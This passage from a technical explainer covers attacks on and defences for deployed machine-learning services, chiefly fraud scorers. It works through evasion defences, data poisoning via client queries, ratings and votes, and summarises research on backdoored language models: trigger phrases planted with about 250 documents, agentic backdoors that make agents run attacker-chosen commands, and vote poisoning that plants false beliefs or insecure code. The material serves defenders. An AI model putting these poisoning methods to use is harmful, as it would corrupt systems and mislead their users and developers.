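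These numbers limit how an operator can respond. Rejecting one query or asking for an extra security check may be acceptable even if most alarms are false, but closing accounts automatically would harm far more honest clients than attackers. Few companies have enough staff to investigate 600 alarms a day.

### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training changes the model itself, so it can work against both repeated queries and transfer. During training, the developer searches for the most damaging small change to each example and then adjusts the model to classify the altered example correctly. If L is the model's error, θ its parameters and δ the change, the developer solves

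minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the search for the inner maximum has to run again as the model changes. Fu and colleagues add that it makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs and often generalises poorly to attacks not used in training.

Adversarial training makes evasion harder. Within 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded about half as often on an adversarially trained ImageNet model as on an ordinary ResNet-50, although the two models also differ in design. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, none of the hard-label attacks that Liu and colleagues tested succeeded on more than 22.5% of images within the same query limit. In 2020, Li and colleagues considered adversarial training an effective defence against substitute models, but a transfer attack described in the previous section fooled an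 adversarially trained model in most cases when allowed fairly large perturbations.

For payments, the developer also has to decide which changes to train on. Training the fraud scorer on $5 changes in the amount would not prepare it for a fraudster who uses a second delivery address 700 kilometres closer.

### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Adversarial training offers no proof that an attack will fail. Certified robustness does, for changes up to a stated size. In randomised smoothing, the service makes many noisy copies of an input, classifies each one and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this label cannot change within an ℓ₂ distance of

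R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

Suppose payment A lies 0.8 units from the fraud scorer's boundary and σ is 0.5. The boundary is then 1.6 standard deviations away, so the scorer blocks 94.5% of the noisy copies. With two classes, p_B is the remaining 5.5%, and the formula gives R = 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. For this linear model, the guaranteed distance equals the distance to the boundary.

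The guarantee holds for any attack within that distance, including a white-box attack with unlimited queries. It ensures only that the label stays the same, not that the label is correct. A fraudster able to make a larger change can still evade the model.

For photographs, the guaranteed distances are small compared with the perturbations in the attack experiments. The service has to estimate p_A by sampling. Even if 1,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label, it can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 1.2, while the usual limit of 0.05 per colour value allows perturbations with an ℓ₂ size of up to about 19.

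Honest clients get slower or more expensive predictions, since 1,000 copies require 1,000 runs of the model. At Ant International's 47 milliseconds per score, running them one after another would take 47 seconds, while the limit for the whole payment is 250 milliseconds. Running them in parallel would save time but not computing power. Qin and colleagues also warn that large noise reduces accuracy and that majority voting can help an attacker estimate the gradient more accurately.

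### What to keep secret

Tramèr and colleagues consider confidentiality critical for models that detect spam or fraud, because an attacker who learns such a model can often evade it. Hiding the parameters and features forces outsiders to learn them through queries, unless they can download a good substitute model.

There is a long-standing argument from cryptography against relying on the secrecy of a model's parameters. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A good key is easy to replace, and using it does not reveal it. A model's parameters make a poor key because each response reveals something about them and replacing them means retraining. Tramèr and colleagues found that the assumption of secrecy failed for every prediction API they investigated.

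Blacklight follows Kerckhoffs's principle more closely. Its design is public, and its only secret is the salt, which the operator can replace whenever it clears the stored fingerprints. Li and colleagues could therefore test it against attackers who knew everything except the salt.

The operator of a fraud scorer can reasonably withhold the parameters, the feature list and any scores that clients don't need, but should give all of them to the people who test the defence. Otherwise the defence may pass only because the testers lacked information that a former employee already has.

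## Poisoning through requests and ratings that become training data

The defences above protect a model that does not change. When an operator retrains its model on data from clients, a client with ordinary access may also be able to alter the model. Whether this works depends mostly on what the operator does with the data after the service responds.

### Four conditions for poisoning by a client

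A client's record affects other people's predictions only if all of the following happen:

1. The operator keeps the record, for example in the query log or the feature store.
2. The record gets a label, or the training method works without one.
3. The record survives filtering, such as checks for missing fields, duplicates and bots.
4. The operator trains a model on the record and puts that model into service.

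Each condition reduces what an attacker can achieve. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 records to a service that stores one query in ten, obtains labels for half of the stored queries and discards a fifth of the labeled ones as suspicious. That leaves 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 400 records for training. If the candidate model then fails its accuracy tests, those 400 records have no effect.

Clients cannot poison a service in this way if its model never learns from their data. Such a service computes F(x; θ) with fixed parameters θ, so it gives the same input the same label no matter how many hostile queries it has received. A client may still find adversarial examples or change what the feature store holds about a card, but both change the inputs rather than θ.

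This protection has to cover every part of the system that adjusts to client traffic. An operator who freezes a neural network but lets a decision threshold or a running average adjust to recent queries is still learning from clients. The protection also doesn't prevent poisoning by other means. An intruder could alter the training database, or the operator could have started from a model that someone else had poisoned. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, similarly treats outsourced training as a separate case, because the operator supplies the training data but an outsider controls the whole training process.

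### Where the labels come from

The source of the labels largely determines what a malicious client has to do.

| Source of the label | Who decides it | What an attacker has to do | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own output | The current model | Send inputs that the model already labels as the attacker wants | None |
| Later outcomes, such as chargebacks | Cardholders and banks | Bring about the outcome | Often weeks |
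| Paid labellers | People under contract | Mislead a labeller or become one | Depends on the backlog |
| Users' ratings | Anyone with an account | Submit ratings | Seconds |

An operator can use the model's own outputs as training labels for free, but those labels are wrong whenever an evasion attack succeeds. If the fraud scorer accepts a fraudulent payment and the operator labels every accepted payment as honest, the adversarial example becomes a mislabelled training record, so the evasion also slightly poisons the training data.

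Later outcomes give the operator an independent check, because a fraudster has little control over whether a cardholder disputes a payment. But an attacker may not need false labels. If attackers make unusual purchases with their own cards and pay for them, the records are correctly labelled as honest, and a model trained on enough of them may start to accept similar payments from stolen cards. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that alter labels, attacks that alter inputs but leave the labels correct, and attacks that alter both. Checking the labels does not reveal the second kind.

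Developers of language models pay people to pick the better of two responses. They then use these preferences to train the model further, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack in which a labeller deliberately reverses some preferences. The resulting model wrote unusually long responses to prompts that began with a particular word, but otherwise behaved much as before. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that preference labels shape a model only indirectly, so the effect of a single reversed label is hard to analyse. The operator can at least trace odd judgments to a person, because paid labellers work under contract.

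Ratings are the easiest labels for an outsider to supply. A merchant's false fraud report, for example, looks much like a true one. Some systems, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, also learn from what users write. Cinà and colleagues recount that Tay learned offensive statements from its users.

### A threshold that follows its own decisions

A service with one feature is enough to show how self-labelled data can move a model. Suppose the feature measures how unusual a payment is. Honest payments average 2 and fraudulent ones average 10. The service accepts payments below a threshold T and treats everything it has accepted as honest. At each retraining, it places T midway between m, the mean of recently accepted payments, and the fixed fraud mean:

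T = (m + 10) / 2

Without an attack, m is 2 and T is 6.

Now an attacker submits payments just under the threshold until they make up a share a of the recently accepted data. The mean becomes

m = 2(1 − a) + aT

With a = 0.4 and a threshold of 6, the mean rises to 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6, and the next retraining sets T to 6.8. The attacker can then submit payments just under 6.8, which moves T to 6.96, and after another round to 6.992. Each increase is a/2 times the previous one, here a fifth, so the threshold never runs away. Substituting the second formula into the first gives the value where it settles:

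T = (12 − 2a) / (2 − a)

| Attacker's share of accepted data | Attacker's payments per 10,000 honest ones | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 1,111 | 6.2 |
| 25% | 3,333 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6,667 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 7.3 |

A fraudulent payment at 6.5, which the original service would block, gets through once the attacker supplies 25% of payments. The attacker has to send many payments for this modest gain and keep sending them, because the threshold falls back to 6 at the first retraining without poisoned data. A small shop's fraud filter might be exposed to this attack, but one group seems unlikely to supply a quarter of the payments at a company like Stripe.

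The result holds if honest payments keep the same average and all fall below the threshold, and if the attacker does not influence the fraud mean. The service must also retrain only on data gathered since the last retraining, and the attacker must keep the same share in every round. Finally, the attacker must know roughly where T is, for example from a binary search.

No later information corrects the service's own labels either. Chargebacks would remove the poison if the attacker used stolen cards, but not if the attacker paid for everything. If the operator also kept older data, the threshold would rise more slowly and then take longer to recover.

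### Searching for the most damaging data

In this example, the best poison is easy to find. A payment further below the threshold raises the mean by less, and one above it never joins the accepted data. With hundreds of features there is no such obvious choice, so researchers treat it as an optimisation problem with two levels:

maximise over P the attacker's gain A(θ*), where θ* minimises the training error L(θ; D ∪ P)

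D is the clean training data, P is the poison, and θ* denotes the parameters produced by training on both together. At the inner level, the operator trains the model as usual. At the outer level, the attacker chooses records based on the model that would result from them. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) describes this as a game in which the defender tries to minimise the model's error and the attacker tries to maximise it.

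The problem takes a lot of computation to solve because it has two levels, and every change to P changes the outcome of training. An attacker attempting evasion can test a changed input with one query, but testing a change to P exactly requires training the model again. Methods for designing poison therefore rely on approximations, such as estimating how a small change to one record would shift the trained parameters.

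Poisoning is also harder for a client because D and the operator's training settings are normally secret. Cinà and colleagues found that most poisoning attacks by outsiders use a substitute model and rely on the poison to transfer, much as evasion attacks do. The attacker also finds out whether the poison worked only after the next model goes into service.

### Learning from a stream

Some models learn continuously instead of in rounds. In online learning, the model adjusts its parameters after each record:

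w_new = w_old − η × (slope of the error on that record)

The learning rate η determines how far one record can move the model, and operators often reduce it over time. The order of the records matters, so an attacker can gain by choosing when to interfere as well as what to send.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, tested poisoning attacks on linear classifiers trained online on spam, handwritten digits, pictures of shoes and artificial data. Each stream had 400 records, and the attacker could modify a limited number of them. When the attacker's goal concerned only the final model, the best attacks usually changed records near the end of the stream. If the learning rate fell quickly, they changed records at the start, because later records hardly affected the model. Models with quickly falling learning rates were also the most vulnerable, which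 Wang and Chaudhuri attribute to their dependence on a few early records.

The attacks did considerably more damage than reversing labels, except on the artificial data. But the attacker knew the entire stream in advance, along with the training method and any defences. A client of a live service does not know what honest records will arrive later.

An attacker's inability to foresee later training data may not protect the operator much. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) studied an attacker who must decide how to alter each record as it arrives, without knowing later records or the distribution they come from. The attacks were still nearly optimal in their experiments. But this attacker can alter each training record as it arrives, whereas a client can add or change only its own records.

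Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) report in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* that, with defences in place and a more realistic attacker, an attack's success depends on how easy the learning problem is. The threshold example suggests one reason. Moving T from 6 to 7 does the operator no harm if no fraudulent payments fall between those values, but a great deal of harm if many do.

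### Models that adapt during use

A model can also learn from clients' queries without a retraining loop. An image classifier trained on clear pictures makes many mistakes when its inputs become foggy or noisy. Test-time adaptation tries to reduce these mistakes by adjusting some of the model's parameters with each batch of inputs it classifies. Because the inputs have no labels, many methods train the model on its own predictions, for example by making it more confident in them. Unless the method filters its inputs, every query meets all four conditions for poisoning as soon as it arrives.

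*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reported significant damage from poisoning only a small share of the inputs. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that early studies exaggerated the danger because their attackers had unrealistic advantages, such as access to the model's current parameters or other clients' inputs, or the chance to send all their poisoned inputs before adaptation began.

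Su and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's design and original parameters, as they would if the operator had started from a well-known public model. The attacker otherwise sees only the responses to their own queries. Every query may change the model, so the repeated comparisons used for evasion no longer work. Instead, the attacker keeps training a substitute model to match the scores that the service returns, and uses it to design the poison. This version of the attack therefore needs scores, not just hard labels.

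The attacker wants the service to misclassify other clients' pictures. Su and colleagues tested seven ways of designing the poison against seven adaptation methods. The table shows the error rates on other clients' corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures when the attacker's inputs are spread evenly through the stream.

| Adaptation method | No poison | Most damaging of the seven attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 73.9% |
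| RPL | 21.0% | 72.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 34.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% |

Without adaptation, the model misclassified 43.8% of these pictures. Compared with this unadapted model, TENT made many more errors under attack, while CoTTA still made fewer than half as many. Switching adaptation off removes the risk of poisoning, but in this test it would have more than doubled the error rate of a service that was not under attack.

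The methods differ mainly in how much new inputs can change the model. TENT and RPL learn from every input without filtering, while CoTTA and ROID average the model's parameters over time, so one bad batch has less effect. The result was milder on the corrupted ImageNet pictures, where poisoning raised TENT's error rate from 63.5% to at most 78.0%, still below the 82.1% of the model without adaptation.

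### The number of poisoned examples and their share

In the threshold example, the effect of poisoning depends only on the attacker's share of the data. For small shares, the threshold rises by about twice that share, so 250 poisoned payments among a million would raise it by 0.0005. A large training set therefore protects this model by diluting the poison, but it doesn't give language models the same protection against some attacks.

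In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

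Clean data probably provides little protection here because it never contains the trigger. Every honest payment in the threshold example pulls the mean back towards 2, but an ordinary web page doesn't similarly counteract a rule about a phrase it does not contain. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the greater dilution. Clean data does provide some protection, since further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar hidden behaviour.

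The attacker in these experiments publishes web pages that a developer later collects, and does not need to be a client of the finished service. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, is closer to what an operator might do with a query log. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, the attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

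They left open whether the hidden behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that it can. They poisoned 0.1% of the text for models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The largest model ran a command of the attacker's choice at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests when the trigger could occur in a user's own request, but for only 10.5% when it was a rare trigger that the attacker would have to plant.

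These rates look high because a single success in 32 attempts is enough to count. If every request were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. The attack also used about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of poison, far more than the 420,000 in 250 documents. The largest model still showed some of the hidden behaviour when poison made up only 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens. But Hu and colleagues gave all their models the same amount of training text, so their results cannot separate the effect of the amount of poison from the effect of its share of the text.

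*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data, in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reliably produced the hidden behaviour, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000. The attacker in this study publishes the model and controls all of its training, whereas no client of a prediction service has that control. The amount of clean data also varied only fourfold, so the study is a much weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, where it varied a hundredfold.

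The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the behaviour stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 successfully poisoned models showed the behaviour in more than 2% of cases without the trigger, compared with 5 of 36 otherwise. This attack also needed at least three times as many examples as the gibberish attack, so an operator should not treat 250 examples as a general threshold for danger.

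In other attacks, the outcome depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to give a model a favourable attitude towards a chosen subject. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. The attitude was meant to appear without a trigger, so clean examples could plausibly counteract it, as honest payments do in the threshold example.

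General damage to a language model also grows with the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. If ε is the poisoned share of the training text, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where C and the exponent a (not the attacker's share in the threshold example) depend on the model and how long it has trained. If training responded smoothly to a little poison, the exponent would normally be 2, and halving the share would reduce the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues try to explain by the influence of rare examples in the data.

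An operator with millions of honest records can therefore expect dilution to help against attempts to shift the model's general behaviour, but should not expect it to help as much against attempts to plant a hidden response to a rare pattern. Most of this evidence comes from language models, and a fraud scorer may behave differently. The scorer with two weights cannot learn an exception for a rare kind of payment, but a large neural network or a collection of decision trees might.

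### What a user can do with prompts and votes

Souly's attacker writes the poisoned documents, but a chatbot's user can only choose a prompt and vote the response up or down. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether these actions are enough to change a model. They report that providers often collect votes from ordinary users and periodically use them to update their models.

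The attack relies on the randomness of a language model's responses. The user asks in a way that makes the model sometimes give the false answer the user wants, and votes for that answer when it appears. The vote has the most effect when the false answer appears about half the time, because the user can't reward an answer that never appears, and rewarding one that always appears changes the model very little. In Hillel and colleagues' tests, the false answer appeared in 43% of responses from GPT-5, 47% from Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% from Zephyr-7B-beta.

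They then trained the two smaller models, which have about 7 billion parameters each, and mainly report results for Zephyr. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of rated responses.

Hillel and colleagues first put the poisoned examples directly into the training data, which users cannot do. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of responses to open-ended questions. These results show that training on preferences can change what a model states as fact as well as its style. However, they are an upper bound and provide little evidence of what a user could achieve.

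The results for an ordinary user were lower and varied much more. The table shows how often the model chose or produced the poisoned answer with the standard training set.

| What the attacker wanted | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the method, up from 5% | Model kept its original answer |
| Belief in false financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Model kept its original answer |
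| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice results are limited evidence that the model learned the false claim, because each question had two options and a model that picked at random would choose the invented animal half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% could mean that the model was close to guessing. In open-ended use, which is how people normally talk to a chatbot, the false facts did not appear even with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. With 5,000 out of 10,000, they appeared in 16% of responses.

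The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in open-ended use with only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to make it accept a fact that contradicts what it has learned. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed after the attack, so an operator who checked only overall quality would probably have missed the attack.

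Dilution did not eliminate the effect of the poison. In the multiple-choice test on financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a rate of 73%, compared with 34% without poison. Hillel and colleagues offer an explanation similar to the one for triggers in web text, which is that the poisoned votes all push in the same direction and votes on unrelated subjects do not counteract them.

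The training method seems to matter more than they acknowledge. Most of their experiments used KTO, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, they report 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended questions. They call these effects comparable, but 11% is far below the 51% and 65% they obtained with KTO on the same task.

Hillel and colleagues assembled the votes themselves and trained openly available models on them rather than attacking a provider's live pipeline, so every poisoned example was kept, labelled and used. A real provider may discard repetitive prompts, train on only a small sample of votes or reject a model that fails its tests. The researchers acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate. One person could supply 200 poisoned examples with a few hundred requests if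 a provider used every vote, but would need tens of thousands of requests if it used one vote in a hundred.

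## Defences in the retraining loop

An operator that trains on client data can check the data at several points before using it to change a live model. Each check misses some attackers, and several checks also slow down learning from honest clients.

### Recording where the data came from

To remove an attacker's data, the operator has to know which records the attacker supplied. It can store the account, arrival time and label source with each record. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand recommends a signed, append-only database, so that nobody can secretly alter an entry. The operator should verify the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails.

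This protects against an intruder who edits stored data. It does not stop a client from submitting harmful data through the serving API, because the database accurately records what the client sent. These records help once the operator notices an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces a wrong prediction back to the training examples responsible for it. If the operator knows which accounts supplied those examples, it can also remove the accounts' other data.

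Inspecting a sample by hand is unlikely to find a small amount of poison. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that finding it gets harder as datasets grow. If a million records include 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 1,000 has a 22% chance of containing any. If the same 250 are among ten million records, the chance is 2.5%, and the inspector would still have to recognise the poison.

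### Capping each client's share

In the one-feature service, an attacker who supplies 40% of the recently accepted payments can raise the threshold from 6 to 7. If the operator caps each client's share of that data at 1% and discards any excess, a single client can raise the threshold only to 6.02, and an attacker needs 40 accounts to supply 40%.

An attacker who splits the payments across 40 accounts still needs 6,667 for every 10,000 honest ones, or about 167 per account. Opening the 39 extra accounts costs little if sign-up is free, and 40 accounts with 1% of all payments each are less conspicuous than one with 40%. But if an ordinary customer makes two payments in the same period, an account with 167 payments just below the threshold still stands out. To make every account look ordinary, the attacker would need over 3,300 accounts, and the operator could search for cards, devices or addresses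 that they share.

A percentage cap also allows each client more records as the training data grows. Once the data exceeds 25,000 records, a 1% cap allows more than the 250 that were enough to plant a hidden response in Souly and colleagues' language models. An operator worried about such attacks should therefore also limit the absolute number of records per client.

The cap also discards records from honest clients. A shop that handles 5% of all payments would lose about four fifths of its records, so the model would learn less about the shop's customers.

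### Delays, sampling and independent labels

Waiting a few weeks before training gives chargebacks time to arrive and the operator time to close suspicious accounts. It does not help against attackers who pay for their own purchases.

Attackers can also exploit a predictable schedule. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its content at known times twice a month. Someone who adds false text to a page shortly before a copy is made can get that text into the copy before other editors correct the page, and one analysis found that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia could be poisoned this way. The guidance recommends random or longer intervals. An operator can similarly vary the period from which it draws training data, although an attacker who submits poison continuously does not need to know the schedule.

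*Sampling* has a limited effect. If the operator keeps one payment in ten at random, poison that made up 40% of the data still makes up 40% on average, so the threshold moves just as far. Sampling helps more against attacks that depend on the number of poisoned examples, because the attacker has to send ten times as many.

Independent labels prevent the model's own mistakes from being used as correct answers in retraining. For example, the operator could have reviewers check a random sample of accepted payments and train only on that sample. This removes fraud that the reviewers recognise, but an attacker can still choose which correctly labelled examples enter the training data. Vassilev and colleagues give malware classification as a realistic case of this, in which attackers submit files to a shared platform and antivirus programs label them.

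### Filtering outliers and robust training

Poisoned records often look unusual, so many defences try to remove outliers before training. Suppose the one-feature service discards accepted payments above 5. An attacker who supplies 40% of the remaining data can then submit payments of 5, which raises the mean to 3.2 and the threshold to 6.6 instead of 7.

A filter works less well if it adapts to recent data. Suppose it discards payments more than 3 above the recent mean. Its limit starts at 5, but each round of poison raises the mean and therefore the limit. The limit and the threshold both end up at 7, where the threshold would be without a filter. A fixed filter avoids this problem, but it would discard honest payments if customers' habits changed.

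Another method, Reject On Negative Impact, excludes a record if adding it makes the model less accurate. It can miss records that each do too little damage to measure, even if thousands of them together change the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that filtering works better when poison makes up a large share of the data, and that some filters failed against malware classifiers poisoned with correctly labelled files. Most of the evidence, including that for the more than 70 defences Cinà and colleagues categorise, comes from research on images.

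Robust training keeps the suspicious records but limits their influence. For example, the service could use the median of accepted payments instead of the mean. If honest payments are normally distributed around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, an attacker with a 40% share can then raise the threshold only to about 6.5. But once the attacker supplies more than half of the data, the median is one of the attacker's payments. The threshold then rises to 8, 9 and 9.5 in successive rounds and approaches 10, the average for fraud. With the mean, the threshold would stop rising at about 7.3.

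For more complex models, the operator can ignore the training records with the largest errors, but these may include records from honest customers with rare habits. No filter can reliably separate poisoned records from unusual but honest ones without some assumption about the attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that hidden triggers are otherwise indistinguishable from natural features of the data.

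### Testing, trial release and rollback

Before release, the operator can test each candidate model on a fixed set of examples whose labels it trusts. Clients must not be able to add to this set, or the test data may contain the same poison as the training data.

A targeted attack can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose the test set has 10,000 payments, including 50 fraudulent ones, two of which lie between 6 and 7. Raising the threshold from 6 to 7 adds two errors, which lowers accuracy by 0.02 percentage points but raises the share of fraud missed by four percentage points. The operator should therefore measure that share separately and compare the old and new models' decisions on payments near the threshold. These tests will not reveal a hidden response if no test example contains its trigger, and a fixed test set becomes less representative as customers' habits change.

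A trial release to a small share of traffic can reveal problems missing from the test set. But if the candidate model scores 1% of payments and a fraudster sends 50, there is about a 60% chance that it scores none of them. The fraudster can also wait for the full release. Since chargebacks may take weeks, a short trial can end before the operator learns which accepted payments were fraudulent. A recommender like Sona, which deploys an updated model every ten minutes, has no time for a long trial.

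If the operator discovers an attack after releasing a model, it can return to an older version. If the model is retrained daily and the attack began three months ago, about 90 versions may be affected, and the operator has to find the last version from before the poisoning. It must also remove the poisoned data from the training set, or the next retraining can undo the rollback.

### Guarantees from dividing the data

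These checks do not guarantee protection against an attack designed to avoid them. A certified defence proves that a prediction will stay the same if the attacker changes no more than a stated amount of training data.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such a guarantee by dividing the data. A hash of each record's contents determines which of k groups the record joins. The operator trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every prediction. Adding or removing one record affects only one group and can therefore change at most one vote. If the leading class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction is safe against

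r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

insertions or deletions. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose 35 of 51 models vote to block a payment and 16 to accept it. Then r is 9, because nine changed votes still leave a majority of 26 to 25. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

The guarantee lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The third column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which at least half of the test images still have a correct, guaranteed label.

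| Dataset | Models | Changes tolerated | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

For CIFAR-10, nine changes are only 0.018% of the 50,000 training images. Using more models gave worse results, because each had too little data to learn the task well. If attackers can change only labels, a version that learns from all the images but divides up the labels tolerates 392 changed labels at 89% accuracy. That version could suit a service with trusted inputs that collects ratings from the public.

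The guarantee assumes that a single record can reverse a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) derives stronger guarantees against changed labels by examining the individual models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. If this is true, dividing the data is optimal to within a constant factor, provided the individual models learn as efficiently as possible.

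An attacker with many accounts can easily exceed a limit of nine records. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) therefore assumes a limit on how long an attack lasts instead of how many records it includes. It trains one model on each month's data and takes a majority vote of the latest 24. If all 24 agree, an attack of any size that began within the last 11 months cannot change the result, because at least 13 of the models are older than the attack. This defence requires timestamps that the attacker cannot forge. It also offers little protection against a patient attacker, who can decide the vote by poisoning more than half of the monthly datasets.

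### A bound on manipulated votes

In *Tuning without Peeking*, Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) prove a different kind of limit for BBoxER, a method that adjusts an existing language model through repeated comparisons. In the version they analyse, a majority vote chooses between two models in each round. The training algorithm receives only the winner's identity, so a manipulated vote has no effect unless it changes the winner.

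Let b be the number of rounds, s the number of votes sampled per round, and m the number of those votes that the attacker can change. The published bound on the probability that the attacker changes the final model is

P ≤ b(2m + 1)/√(2πs)

The constant is too small by a factor of two. The proof assumes that no exact vote count has a probability above 1/√(2πs), which is 0.040 for 100 votes. The actual probability of a 50–50 split is 0.080 when each vote is equally likely to go either way. The right-hand side should therefore be doubled:

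P ≤ 2b(2m + 1)/√(2πs)

The correction does not affect how the bound scales. To keep the same guarantee, m can grow only in proportion to √s/b. In a single round with 10,000 votes, an attacker who controls 10 of them (0.1%) has at most a 17% chance of changing the winner. With a million votes, a similar limit applies to an attacker who controls about 100 (0.01%). More votes therefore protect the operator against a group of fixed size, but not against one that controls a fixed share of accounts.

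The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system, but it assumes that honest votes are independent and equally likely to favour a given model. That assumption is doubtful if the same people vote in every round, because their earlier votes helped to choose the models they now compare. The bound covers the worst case, in which honest voters are evenly divided. If 6,000 of 10,000 prefer one model, the attacker has to reverse about 1,000 votes.

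The guarantee weakens over many rounds. Some of the experiments used 150 rounds and 7,473 mathematics problems, each counting as one vote. With those numbers, both versions of the bound exceed 1 and so guarantee nothing, even if the attacker changes only one vote per round. Keeping the corrected bound below 10% would take about 13 million votes per round. The bound also does not apply to ordinary training, where each record can influence the model in much more detail than a single vote can.

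### Learning quickly or resisting manipulation

An operator can make its model harder to poison by giving new data less weight. If the one-feature service moves its estimate of the mean only a tenth of the way towards the latest data at each retraining, an attacker with a 40% share needs nine retrainings, instead of one, to get a payment at 6.5 accepted. The threshold still approaches 7, so the operator has more time to notice the attack but isn't permanently protected. The service also adapts more slowly when honest customers' habits change, taking seven retrainings to make half of the adjustment.

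*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attackers who poison a limited number of training rounds from those who continue as long as the model learns. Slower learning helps mainly against the first group, whose influence can fade before it does much damage.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, express the trade-off as a choice of training settings that minimise

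loss without an attack + κ × guaranteed maximum loss under attack

A larger κ (kappa) gives more weight to resisting attacks. Unlike most certified defences, this one covers an attacker who watches every update and adapts to it. So far, guarantees exist only for estimating means and for linear classifiers. They also depend on each record having a fixed probability of being poisoned, which an attacker could increase by opening more accounts.

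Operators lose more by relying on older data in some tasks than in others. Wang and Feizi trained models to classify news headlines, using either the latest month of data or the latest twelve months.

| Category | Accuracy with one month | Accuracy with twelve months |
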